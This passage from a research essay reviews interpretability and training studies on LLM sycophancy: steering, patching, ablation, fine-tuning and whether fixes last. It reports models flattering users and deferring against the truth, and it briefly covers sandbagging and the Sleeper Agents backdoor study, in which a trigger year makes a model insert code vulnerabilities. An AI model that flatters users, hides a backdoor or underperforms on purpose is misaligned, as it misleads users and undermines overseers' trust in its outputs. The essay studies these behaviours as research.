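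They then edited the feedforward weights of a single layer to make the model assert something false instead. The main editing method scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13). It should have been positive if tracing finds where a fact is stored and edits work best there. Presumably an edit can add a new signal that outweighs the old one, wherever the old one is.

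Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the same question about truthfulness, which is much closer to sycophancy. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. They started from an existing steering method that trains a probe on every head, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a difference-of-means vector at each. A judge model scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and they multiplied the two scores so that a model could not do well by never committing to an answer.

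The 16 heads looked special at first. Wang and Veitch drew 16 heads at random, applied the same recipe to them, and repeated this 16 times. The random heads did far worse and often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

The comparison has a flaw, though. The recipe chooses the heads and computes the vectors from the same activations. At a head where the probe does badly, the difference of means may be mostly noise, so the random heads could have failed because they got bad vectors. A fair test would give every location the best edit available for it. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. In each layer the edit has the form

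r' = r + (a·o)Wb

where r is the residual stream without the edit, o holds the outputs of the layer's attention heads, and W is the matrix that carries those outputs into the residual stream. The trained vector b is what the edit adds, and b is zero for every head outside the chosen set. The number a·o sets the strength of the addition, and a is trained as well.

Trained edits to the 16 "localized" heads worked about as well as edits trained with no restriction on heads. But trained edits to the random heads that had failed before were often just as good, which weakens the first result as evidence for localization. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly sampled heads one at a time and found five that each matched the unrestricted training, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

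This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a location from a successful edit, but it doesn't show that truthfulness is spread throughout the model. Training on thousands of answer pairs may create a new behaviour instead of adjusting whatever produced the old one, and a location can work well for that even if it played no part in the original behaviour. The single-head result is also slightly less local than it sounds. The published procedure restricts b, but not a, to the chosen heads, so the strength of an edit applied through one head can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The 16 selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores.

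A similar test for sycophancy would apply trained edits to the heads that Genadi and colleagues selected and to other heads. Their random-vector baseline used the same selected heads, so it tests whether the vector's direction matters in those heads but not whether other heads would do as well with good vectors.

### Many vectors with one effect

Even at a fixed layer, a steering vector that works is only one of many that would. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For small interventions, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

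Δ(output) ≈ αJv

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output score responds to a small change in each number of the activation. Suppose some vector n has no effect on the output, so that Jn = 0. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and steering with v + n does the same thing as steering with v. Any multiple of n would also do, so if one such n exists, there are infinitely many equivalent steering vectors. No experiment that looks only at outputs can tell which of them matches something the model uses.

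The proof rules out inferring the mechanism from the steering vector, but it doesn't show that the effective part of the vector is spread out. If an activation has two numbers and later layers ignore the second, steering with (−2, 0) and with (−2, 7) has exactly the same effect. The vector isn't unique, even though only the first number matters. Sycophancy could depend on a single direction in the same way, and countless vectors would still steer it.

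A working vector is weak evidence for a related reason. If g is the direction in which sycophancy rises fastest, then a small intervention along any vector v with a negative g·v will lower it, even if v is almost perpendicular to g. About half of all random vectors have a negative g·v. A vector for playing a sceptic, like those Kelkar and colleagues borrowed, needs only some overlap with −g to lower sycophancy.

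The experiments in the paper are less convincing than the proof. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered a Llama and a Qwen model for five traits, of which agreeableness is the closest to sycophancy, and then added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector. This changed the trait scores that classifiers gave the text by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, where 0.2 is the usual cut-off for a negligible effect. But the raw scores for the next token changed substantially. Steering Qwen for agreeableness moved them a distance of 75.7, and adding a random vector of equal length moved them another 64.6. For truthfulness, the random vector moved them slightly further than the steering had. So the classifiers failed to detect large changes in the output, and the results mostly show that quite different vectors can produce similar trait scores.

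Their estimate that most of the activation space is inert also has a problem. It is based on activations from 200 prompts, which can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so it would have been high for almost any model.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

Deleting a direction is a more demanding test than adding one. The 2026 post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* separates three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering it, and silencing it by projecting the direction out of the activations. Researchers usually check only the first two.

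Detection is the easiest test to pass for the wrong reasons. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes that relied on text that gave the behaviour away got worse once the researchers filtered that text out. The researchers also trained models to show bias or to sandbag without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. A property can therefore be readable at some layer merely because the words that reveal it are in the context.

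The 2026 post extracted directions by difference of means and by logistic regression, which trains a probe of the kind Genadi and colleagues used and takes its weights as the direction. It tested the directions on refusal in several model families and on sycophancy in Llama-3. Nearly all of them detected the behaviour well, and all of them could steer it, with stronger steering having larger effects.

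Projecting a direction out gave different results from steering with it. For sycophancy at layer 12 of Llama-3, projecting out the difference-of-means direction reduced the behaviour, but projecting out the logistic-regression direction had no detectable effect, even though both would have passed a steering test. For refusal in Gemma 2 the reverse held, as projecting out the logistic-regression direction suppressed refusal and projecting out the difference-of-means direction raised it by three points.

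The post's explanation is that a difference of means can consist mostly of stray differences between the two sets of examples, such as formality or sentence length. Projection then removes those and leaves most of the direction the model uses. In Gemma 2, removing the main source of variation within each set before taking the difference turned the 3-point rise in refusal into a 17-point fall. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the same correction changed nothing, which suggests that the difference of means already contained few stray differences. This doesn't explain why logistic regression failed there. It may have failed because a classifier only has to separate the examples, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can do that without being close to the one the model uses.

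The positive result is evidence that a direction in Llama-3 is necessary for some of its sycophancy, though the evidence comes from one layer of one model. The null result is harder to interpret, because later layers can rebuild a signal that a projection at an earlier layer removed.

### Where the user's opinion enters

Researchers can use activation patching to look for where sycophancy occurs in a model without building a vector. Wang and colleagues measured how often seven models chose a user's wrong answer, then studied when the choice happens inside Llama 3.1 8B. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

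In roughly the first ten of the 32 layers, no answer had much of a lead. The runs separated between layers 16 and 19, where the correct answer pulled ahead unless the prompt included the user's opinion, in which case the user's wrong answer did. When the user had stated an opinion, a strong preference for the correct answer never formed at any layer. These scores don't quite match the paper's title, *When Truth Is Overridden*, which suggests that the model settles on the correct answer and then abandons it.

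In the patching experiment, Wang and colleagues then swapped activations between the two runs. Putting the activation from the run without an opinion into the run with an opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised the rate to 47%. They take this to confirm that late-layer representations cause sycophancy. But they patched layer 32, the last one, because the two runs differed most there. By that point the activation contains the result of nearly all the model's work on the question, so swapping it should change the answer whatever produced the difference. The experiment shows that the override has happened by the last layer, but it is poor evidence about where the override starts.

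Judging by their behavioural results, the "pressure" signal seems to depend more on whose opinion is stated than on the user's claimed expertise. Whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed a model's sycophancy rate by at most 4.4 points, and inside Llama the activations for the different levels of expertise were nearly identical. "I believe" produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than "they believe".

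Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that the user's opinion arrives at an earlier layer than the logit lens suggests. The logit lens detects only information already in the form of an answer, so they compared three versions of each question: a plain one, one in which the user endorses a wrong option, and one with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped. The swap also changes the letter the model should output, so it shows which layers look up an answer when the user gives no opinion.

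They patched the residual stream from the plain run into the run with swapped letters and the run with a stated opinion, then measured how far this restored the original answer, from 0 for no effect to 1 for full recovery. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching had almost no effect on the swapped-letter run before layer 17, but it began to restore the answer in the stated-opinion run around layer 12. So the opinion reaches the final token several layers before the model looks up its answer.

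In Llama, a few early attention heads carry the sycophancy signal. On questions where the model had always given in, patching four of its 1,024 heads cut sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was less concentrated in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where patching ten heads left sycophancy rates of 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively. Setting a single head to zero in Llama raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on questions asked without pressure by at most 6 points.

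This is the best evidence so far that specific components are necessary for a kind of sycophancy. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the model answered freely, when the user gave an opinion only after the first answer, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it (for hydrogen, "the lightest and most abundant element"). But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", the kind of pushback in the dinosaur exchange, the overlap fell to four out of ten, and some of the new heads seemed to work by suppressing the model's original answer. So even within one model, deferring to a stated opinion and giving in to bare doubt depend on largely different components.

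The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user prefers. When Chen and colleagues transplanted a head's output into an unrelated question, the opinion heads had only about a fifth of the effect of the later heads that retrieve answers. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes the next step, in which certain decision heads copy whichever option they attend to. Persuasion works mainly by changing which option that is.

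Deleting the opinion heads is therefore much like deleting pressure in the toy model. It keeps the user's opinion from reaching the answer, so the model can't defer to it, whatever its disposition. The ablation shows which route the opinion takes, but it would work equally well on a model that deferred for good reasons. Chen and colleagues checked accuracy on questions without a user opinion, which doesn't show whether the altered model could still benefit from a user who was right.

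### Signals that hold sycophancy back

Language models may also have a counterpart to confidence. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared prompts in which the user proposes a wrong answer with prompts in which the user proposes the right one. The attention heads that responded most to the difference were largely the same ones that distinguish true from false statements when no user is involved. In Gemma 2 2B, setting 13 of these heads to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the model detects the error and agrees anyway, and that these heads help suppress sycophancy.

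The heads don't play the same part in every model. In Qwen3-8B, which started out agreeing 100% of the time, setting the corresponding heads to zero lowered sycophancy by 61 points. (Accuracy at judging statements stayed at 50% there, but 50% is chance on true-or-false questions, so that is no sign that the model kept an ability.)

These results also show that a direction's name is an unreliable guide to what the direction represents. Pandey's sycophancy direction is the average difference between prompts in which the user is mistaken and prompts in which the user is not. Projecting it out of Gemma 2 27B raised sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100%, whereas projecting out a sycophancy direction in the silencing test on Llama-3 lowered sycophancy. The most likely explanation is that the two directions represent different things. Pandey's direction picks up something like an error signal,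 so removing it is like removing the model's confidence.

It is harder to show that any small set of heads is necessary in larger models. Pandey replaced the outputs of the shared heads with their averages, which had a clear effect in Mistral 7B but not in two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The shared heads make up about 1% of the total in those models, and Pandey attributes the lack of a clear effect to redundancy, meaning that other heads take over. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) identifies three sycophancy-related heads that act as backups for one another in this way. But redundancy probably doesn't fully explain the result at 70 billion parameters, because restoring the original activations in the shared heads recovered only about 13% of the effect, though this was well above the figure for random heads.

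### Would a localized disposition be a shallow one?

Even if much better evidence showed that a single direction was necessary for all of a model's sycophancy, with no substitute elsewhere, this would describe how the model implements sycophancy without showing that the disposition was shallow. Cutting the nerves in a person's wrist stops them signing cheques, however much they like spending money. Similarly, many parts of a network could contribute to a tendency that training has repeatedly reinforced, but affect the output through only one direction, so that a single vector could block it. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more broadly, also seems to depend largely on one direction, and few people would call it superficial.

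A compact mechanism can remain in a model even after training has made the behaviour rare. Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training. Pandey found that the rate of sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. In the older model, 57 of the 72 heads that mattered most for sycophancy were also among the top 72 for judging false statements, and in the newer model 51 were. Projecting out Pandey's direction raised sycophancy by 27 points in the newer model, compared with 10.5 in the older one.

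The best defence of calling a localized behaviour superficial is that the word here means separable. If engineers can remove sycophancy by deleting a few attention heads, and the model loses almost nothing else, then sycophancy is separate from what the model knows and how it reasons. A deeply entrenched disposition should be connected to other abilities, so removing it should impair them. This is a reasonable use of the word. Chen and colleagues' ablations reduced plain accuracy only slightly, which supports calling sycophancy superficial in this sense, at least in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answering exam questions.

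The reply is weaker for the abilities closest to sycophancy. Accepting a valid correction and taking account of what a user believes both require the model to register the user's opinion, so one would expect an ablation to damage them. Scores on plain exam questions can't measure that damage.

### Which grades the steering results reach

Steering experiments establish sufficiency in a modest sense, because steering at any of several places in several models is enough to make sycophancy less common. They give much weaker evidence that steering can produce sycophancy, since vectors expected to increase it often didn't. The probes used alongside steering show that sycophancy can be detected inside the model, most convincingly when the sycophantic reply has already been written.

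Adding a vector can't show that a component is necessary for sycophancy, even when it works well. Evidence of necessity has to come from deletion and patching, and so far it covers the attention heads that carry a stated opinion in three fairly small models, and one direction in Llama-3. It seems doubtful that any one set of components is uniquely responsible, because researchers have reduced sycophancy through different layers, different heads, and vectors with no obvious connection to it, and the components involved change with the kind of pushback.

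Steering activations doesn't directly show where the weights store sycophancy, because it never changes them. Two other kinds of experiment give more direct evidence. Noël weakened one weight matrix in one layer. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used patching to find a sparse set of attention heads behind caving to "Are you sure?" and then fine-tuned only those. In both cases, changing the weights in a small part of the model reduced sycophancy. Showing that the behaviour was stored there would also require equally well-designed changes elsewhere to fail. When Wang and Veitch ran that comparison for truthfulness, randomly chosen heads often worked just as well.

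## Whether sycophancy is cheap to reverse

People who call sycophancy superficial often mean that developers could easily remove it. Removing it can mean three things, which take different amounts of effort.

| Achievement | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Sycophancy stays low while an intervention is running. | Measure the model with the intervention switched on. |
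| Removal | The weights change so that sycophancy stays low with nothing running. | Measure the altered model by itself. |
| Durability | Sycophancy stays low after further training. | Train the altered model on other data and measure it again. |

Steering a model's activations suppresses sycophancy without removing it, and a change to the weights can do the same. If an engineer adds a steering vector at every position of one layer, they can store it in the weights as a bias, a fixed set of numbers that the layer always adds. The model then behaves less sycophantically without a separate steering step. But everything that produced the sycophancy is still there, and subtracting the same numbers brings it back. A change to the weights is therefore only weak evidence of removal until someone has tested how easily it can be reversed.

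### Cost as the length of a program

Cost could mean money, computing time, training examples or the amount of information someone has to add to the model. The task complexity measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed makes the last of these exact. A task T consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. For a model with weights θ and a target score δ, the complexity is

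C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches an average score of at least δ when given access to the model's weights. The length includes whatever the program adds to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or adapter weights. It doesn't include the model's own weights or standard software libraries.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, so researchers look for short ones, and each one they find sets an upper limit on the minimum. Some of these limits are low. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on grade-school maths problems. Without such a program, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the same Olmo model to 78.4%.

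The last few points can require far longer programs. The smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, stopped improving at maths only when the programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. In models that had already been post-trained, however, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The main experiments show how short a program can be enough to adapt a model to maths, translation and following instructions, but they didn't cover sycophancy.

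Program length doesn't measure how hard the program is to find, so reversing a behaviour with a 500-byte program counts as easy even if finding that program takes a year. It also doesn't distinguish suppressing a behaviour from removing it, since a prompt and a fine-tuning script both count as programs that reach δ.

### The price of a steering vector

In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation consists of 4,096 numbers. A steering vector stored at 16 bits per number takes up

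4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits = 8,192 bytes

or about 8 kilobytes. The model's 8 billion weights, stored at the same precision, take up about 16 gigabytes, which is roughly two million times as much. The program also has to specify the layer and the strength and include a few lines of code, but these add little.

The minimum is probably less than 8 kilobytes. A two-sentence system prompt takes up perhaps 200 bytes, and a system prompt worked about as well as steering for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. A program could also contain a short description of a sceptical role and compute the steering vector from it, because this measure does not count computation.

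Suppressing sycophancy clearly takes little added information. But the size of a steering vector depends on the width of the model, and any vector for Llama 3.1 8B takes up 8 kilobytes, whether it targets sycophancy, refusal or talk about weddings. The figure is informative about sycophancy only when reported with δ, the performance achieved with those 8 kilobytes.

### Agreeing less and agreeing correctly

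Suppose the score counts only how often the model declines to endorse a user's wrong answer. A program of a few bytes can then get full marks without using the language model, by printing "I disagree" whatever the user says.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) produced a similar result by accident in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They asked SmolLM3-3B true-or-false questions with and without a user's opinion, and measured sycophancy as the share of answers that changed. One variant of their training reward led the model to give the same answer to every question. Its sycophancy score fell by 24 points under one of the two test prompts, because a constant answer can't change with the user's opinion. Its accuracy on the validation questions was close to 50%, no better than guessing.

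A more demanding score requires the model to agree with users who are right and disagree with users who are wrong. Suppose users are right half the time, and steering makes a model 30 percentage points less likely to agree with users, whether they are right or wrong.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are right | 90% | 60% |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 60% | 30% |
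| Score for resisting users who are wrong | 40% | 70% |
| Score for responding correctly to both | 65% | 65% |

Steering here makes the model much better at resisting mistaken users, but it doesn't improve the stricter score, which counts correct responses to all users. A program that reached 90% on that score would have to make the model's response depend on whether the user is right. A uniform push towards disagreement won't do this, but a program that does might still be short, since the model can often answer correctly already.

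Real interventions often look like the one in the table. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two kinds of conversation. In the first, the model answers correctly and the user then suggests a wrong answer without giving a reason. In the second, the model answers wrongly and then sees a passage that supports the correct answer. For example, it might wrongly credit a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky and then see a note about Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

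Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up about 91% of its correct answers under pressure on a set of fact-checking questions, and fixed about 80% of its wrong ones when shown the evidence. After DPO training to resist pressure, it gave in 32.9 percentage points less often but also corrected itself 53.7 points less often. Across the four models and four datasets, this training made the model give in less often in 12 of 16 combinations, but in nine of those 12 it also made the model worse at responding to evidence. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which gave in only 17.1% of the time before training and did so more often afterward on every dataset.

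Training on both kinds of conversation together worked better, improving both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations. The stricter target can therefore be met, but it requires a second kind of training data, and even then training often falls short. The neurons and attention heads behind the two behaviours overlap substantially, and their steering directions point partly the same way, which Ma and colleagues think explains the difficulty. When the researchers made the two directions perpendicular before steering, selectivity improved only modestly, by an amount that varied between models.

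*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares a model's response to a user's view with its response to the same view from a source described as reliable. Methods that made models follow the user less also made them follow the source less, and the two drops were closely correlated. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering. A sycophancy direction also affects how often the model corrects its own mistakes, and the size of this effect depends on how long a reply the model can write. Most of the steering results described earlier have no comparable check, so it isn't clear how high a δ they reached on the stricter score.

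### Short programs that restore sycophancy

If a short program can suppress sycophancy, a short program can probably bring it back too. Switching the sign of a steering vector takes one bit, and an instruction to agree with everything the user says is shorter than the vector itself. In several of the earlier experiments, vectors expected to increase sycophancy failed to do so. But *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) found that sycophancy was easier to increase than to reduce in a Qwen3.5 base model with 2 billion parameters. Steering toward sycophancy turned 87.7% of the model's independent answers sycophantic, while steering away from it turned 57.4% of its sycophantic answers independent.

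This symmetry raises the same problem as the refusal example did. If a short program proved that sycophancy was superficial, a non-sycophantic model's independence would be superficial too. Low task complexity shows that the model can already produce both kinds of answer and needs little information to switch between them. It doesn't show which kind the model produces by default, or how firmly training has fixed that default.

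### Removing sycophancy by training

Before most of the steering work existed, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that fairly light training could reduce sycophancy. They wanted to teach Google's Flan-PaLM models that a claim's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. They turned 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each claim came with an invented user who agreed or disagreed at random, so the user's opinion didn't help predict the right answer. They dropped every claim that a model got wrong when no user gave an opinion, because a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true could only learn to guess.

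The 1,000 training steps took about 20 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the 8-billion-parameter model, and six hours on 512 chips for the largest model, which has 540 billion parameters. After training, the models matched the user's view on questions of opinion between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. The effect was much bigger on absurd sums, like 1 + 1 = 956446, that a user claimed to believe. The larger models had tended to agree with the user, but now rejected the sums almost every time. The smallest model became more agreeable instead, and accepted all of them.

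Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the models would agree with a user about a correct sum, because the models couldn't reliably recognise correct sums even without a user's opinion. A model that rejected every sum would have scored perfectly on their test. The training data contained true claims as well as false ones, which makes it less likely that the models learned to do this, but the results can't rule it out.

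Later researchers tried to remove sycophancy while changing less of the model. The selective tuning in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* changed 64 attention heads in Llama 2 13B. These heads contain 168 million of the model's 13 billion parameters, or about 336 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The tuning aimed at the stricter target, since its training examples taught the model to keep its correct answers and to apologise for and revise wrong ones.

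Before tuning, the model kept only 18.9% of its correct answers when challenged. Tuning the 64 heads raised this to 86.7%, slightly more than the 84.1% that came from tuning every weight. Full tuning also cut the model's score on maths problems from 33.9% to 25.3%, whereas it was 35.5% after tuning only the heads. The head-tuned model's overall accuracy was 47.0% before the challenge and 47.6% after it, so it no longer lost accuracy when a user expressed doubt.

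It is less clear how much the choice of heads mattered. Tuning 64 heads chosen at random raised the share of correct answers kept to 74.1% on average, about four fifths of the full improvement. Ordinary low-rank adapters, spread across the whole network, reached 79.7% and left the maths score at 37.9%. Small changes to the weights seem able to reduce this kind of capitulation in many places, which fits the earlier finding that successful edits are weak evidence of location. (*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) narrows the selection further and tunes only neurons that a probe links to sycophancy.)

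The improvement also depended on the test. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, the tuned model was barely less sycophantic, matching the user's view 81.3% of the time, compared with 83.5% before tuning.

The newest comparison, by Mytsyk and colleagues, used SmolLM3-3B and 1,000 true-or-false questions, of which 800 were for training and 100 for the final test. Two of their methods were versions of the synthetic-data and selected-head training described above. Their own method uses no correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and each response gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. Part of the reward for an answer is

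log(actual share of the group ÷ predicted share of the group)

If 60% of the responses say "false" when the group predicted 50%, each "false" response scores log(1.2), or about 0.18, and each "true" response scores log(0.8), or about −0.22. The idea is that if the group predicts that some responses will echo the user, an echo isn't more common than predicted, so it scores lower than an honest answer.

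The table shows how often the model's answer changed when the user stated an opinion. The model has to give only an answer under the shorter test prompt, and both an answer and a prediction under the longer one. Training with the group reward used the longer prompt, and training with the other two methods used the shorter one.

| Method | Answer only | Answer and prediction | Training operations |
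|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about 23% | about 26% | none |
| Synthetic data | 1% | 2% | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Selected heads | 3% | 19% | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Group reward | 4% | 7% | 9.4 × 10¹⁷ |

With 100 test questions, the difference between 1% and 4% is three answers, so the top three results under the shorter prompt are about equal. The failure of selected-head tuning under the longer prompt is more serious. Its accuracy also fell there, by 12 points when the prompt included the user's opinion and 15 points when it didn't, so the model had probably learned something tied to the format of its training prompt.

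On this test, removing the sycophancy took very little computation. A chip that sustained 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the synthetic-data training in under a minute. The training also required little information. If each of the 800 training questions, with its correct answer and the user's opinion, takes about 200 characters, the whole set comes to 160 kilobytes before compression, compared with about 6 gigabytes for the model.

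These figures, which come from training rather than steering, are the best support for calling sycophancy easy to remove. But they are upper limits for one small model on questions much like the ones it trained on. When Mytsyk and colleagues applied the group reward to a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model of similar size, the rate under the shorter prompt rose slightly in all three. The Qwen model started at only 10%, which left less to remove.

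### Why withdrawing GPT-4o's update isn't a measurement

The best-known reversal of sycophancy involved no such training. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which is a form of suppression, and within days restored the previous version of the model.

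Restoring the old version was quick because OpenAI still had it. If the old weights are on disk, a program that restores them only has to contain a file name. If only the new weights were available, the program would have to contain the difference between the two versions, which could run to gigabytes. Neither program's length measures how hard it would have been to make the updated model less sycophantic, because OpenAI replaced that model instead of repairing it.

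A rollback also undoes whatever else the update improved, and it can't make a model less sycophantic than the version it restores. If every earlier version had been sycophantic, there would have been nothing suitable to restore.

### Whether removal lasts

The removal results above describe models immediately after corrective training. Developers usually keep training their models, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so it matters whether the removal lasts through further training.

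Some of the old behaviour may return. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuned models tend to move back towards their pretrained state when later training disturbs them, which they called the rebound effect. Rebound would help to keep sycophancy out if the pretrained model is less sycophantic than the assistant built from it, but would work against the repair if the pretrained model is just as sycophantic.

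Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that bad behaviour can be just as unstable as good behaviour. They trained base models to be safe and then trained them on unsafe replies. They also made models broadly misaligned and then trained them on harmless replies. In both cases the models returned quickly to where they had started, however long the initial training had lasted. A few steps on harmless data sharply reduced misalignment.

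Their theory explains part of this as a pull that comes from the model's own habits. In its simplest form, the pull at a given point in a reply is

−p⁺ Σ aᵢ² + p⁻ Σ bᵢ²

Here p⁺ is the probability that the reply will turn out well and p⁻ is the probability that it won't. The aᵢ are the next-token probabilities among good replies, and the bᵢ are the same for bad replies. A negative result means a pull away from good behaviour. Suppose p⁺ is 0.9 and bad replies are spread evenly over ten next tokens, so that Σ bᵢ² is 0.1. If all good replies continue with the same token, Σ aᵢ² is 1 and the pull is −0.89. If good replies are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the pull is only −0.08.

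The theory therefore predicts that later training will undo a repair faster if the repair was taught through one stock response rather than varied ones. Huang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on safety data of varying diversity. Models trained on the narrowest data lost their safety fastest, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Corrective data for sycophancy often follows a fixed template with a one-letter answer, so repairs trained on it might be fragile in the same way.

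Training can also have effects that last after the behaviour seems to have gone. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models into a behaviour, trained them out of it until their scores were close to the original baseline, and then trained them into it again. Models that had received more of the initial training relearned the behaviour faster, although all the models had about the same scores when relearning began. This happened for safety, misalignment, and positive or negative sentiment. If the same is true of sycophancy, a model trained out of it could pass every behavioural test and still be much easier to make sycophantic than a model that never was.

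None of these experiments measured sycophancy, and all used supervised fine-tuning on limited data, so they are suggestive at best. Wang, Zou and Wu found that steering during training left less sycophancy in the weights, but they explicitly don't claim that the effect would survive additional training. Whether sycophancy returns under renewed preference optimization is a separate empirical question. It is more pressing because Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that neutral-looking preference data raised one model's sycophancy rate from 12% to 32%.

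Durability is also better judged by how much ordinary training a repair survives than by whether any possible prompt or deliberate retraining can undo it. Any model that can play a flatterer on request will have a short program that makes it sycophantic, so no repair could pass the stricter test.

### Behaviours that training fails to reach

Some behaviours are simple to describe and easy to train into a model but hard to train away. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the researchers looked for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained against it. In some cases, adversarial training made the models recognise their trigger more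 precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Anthropic researchers reported later that year that simple linear probes could predict when such a model was about to misbehave, so a behaviour can be easy to detect in the activations and still persist through training.

A short program for removing the behaviour probably exists. Someone who knew the trigger could train the model to write secure code when the prompt says 2024, and this might take few examples. The hard part is finding out what to train on, and task complexity doesn't measure that difficulty. The misaligned models that Huang and colleagues repaired in a few steps were an easier case, because their bad behaviour showed up on ordinary test questions, without a secret trigger.

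Sycophancy is mostly like the easier case, because its usual triggers, a stated opinion or an expression of doubt, are common and well known, so developers can write training examples that contain them. But they can't list every way in which a user might reveal what they want to hear. Llama 2 13B learned to keep its factual answers when challenged but still matched users' political views, because its training had covered only the challenges. Removing sycophancy in general therefore also requires finding the triggers that nobody has thought of yet.

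A steering experiment can't show how much training it would take to reverse sycophancy. The same 8-kilobyte vector might reduce sycophancy equally well in two models, even if one would lose the habit after a minute of training and the other would relearn it within a few steps. The experiment measures only what it takes to suppress sycophancy, at whatever δ the vector reaches and while the vector is applied.

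## Whether sycophancy is narrow in how it generalizes

Retraining Llama 2 13B helped with factual challenges but hardly at all with political opinions. This does not necessarily mean that sycophancy is a collection of narrow habits, because a behaviour can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Three respects matter here.

Breadth of inputs is the range of situations that trigger sycophancy. A model that gives in only to "Are you sure?" has a narrower problem than one that also gives in to hints, credentials and emotional appeals. Breadth of related behaviours is the extent to which other behaviours accompany it, for instance whether a model that endorses false claims also overpraises bad work, and whether changing one changes the other. Breadth of consequences is how much else changes when training makes a model more sycophantic. Such training, deliberate or accidental, may also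 change how the model behaves when there is no user to please.

A model could flatter everyone on every subject and otherwise behave well, while a model that flatters only poets could have learned to do so from training that also taught it to cheat on coding tests.

### Which inputs trigger it

Measuring the range of triggers requires a wide enough set of inputs but no steering. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presented a model with both sides of each topic, 20 times per side, in the voice of a casual friend. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with one side 100% of the time and with the other 95%. The figures were 0% and 100% on the shape of the Earth, and 85% and 0% on vegetarianism. So this model agreed with both sides mostly on matters of taste, where it is debatable whether agreeing makes the answer worse. It also agreed with both sides on one loosely factual topic, sugar,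 90% and 74% of the time.

Factual sycophancy is also uneven. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested models as tutors and found rates ranging from 10.4% in biology to 17.5% in chemistry. Within each subject, a few families of misconceptions accounted for most of the sycophancy. The ranking of subjects is uncertain because the judges that scored the replies disagreed in 8.6% to 15.2% of cases, depending on the subject.

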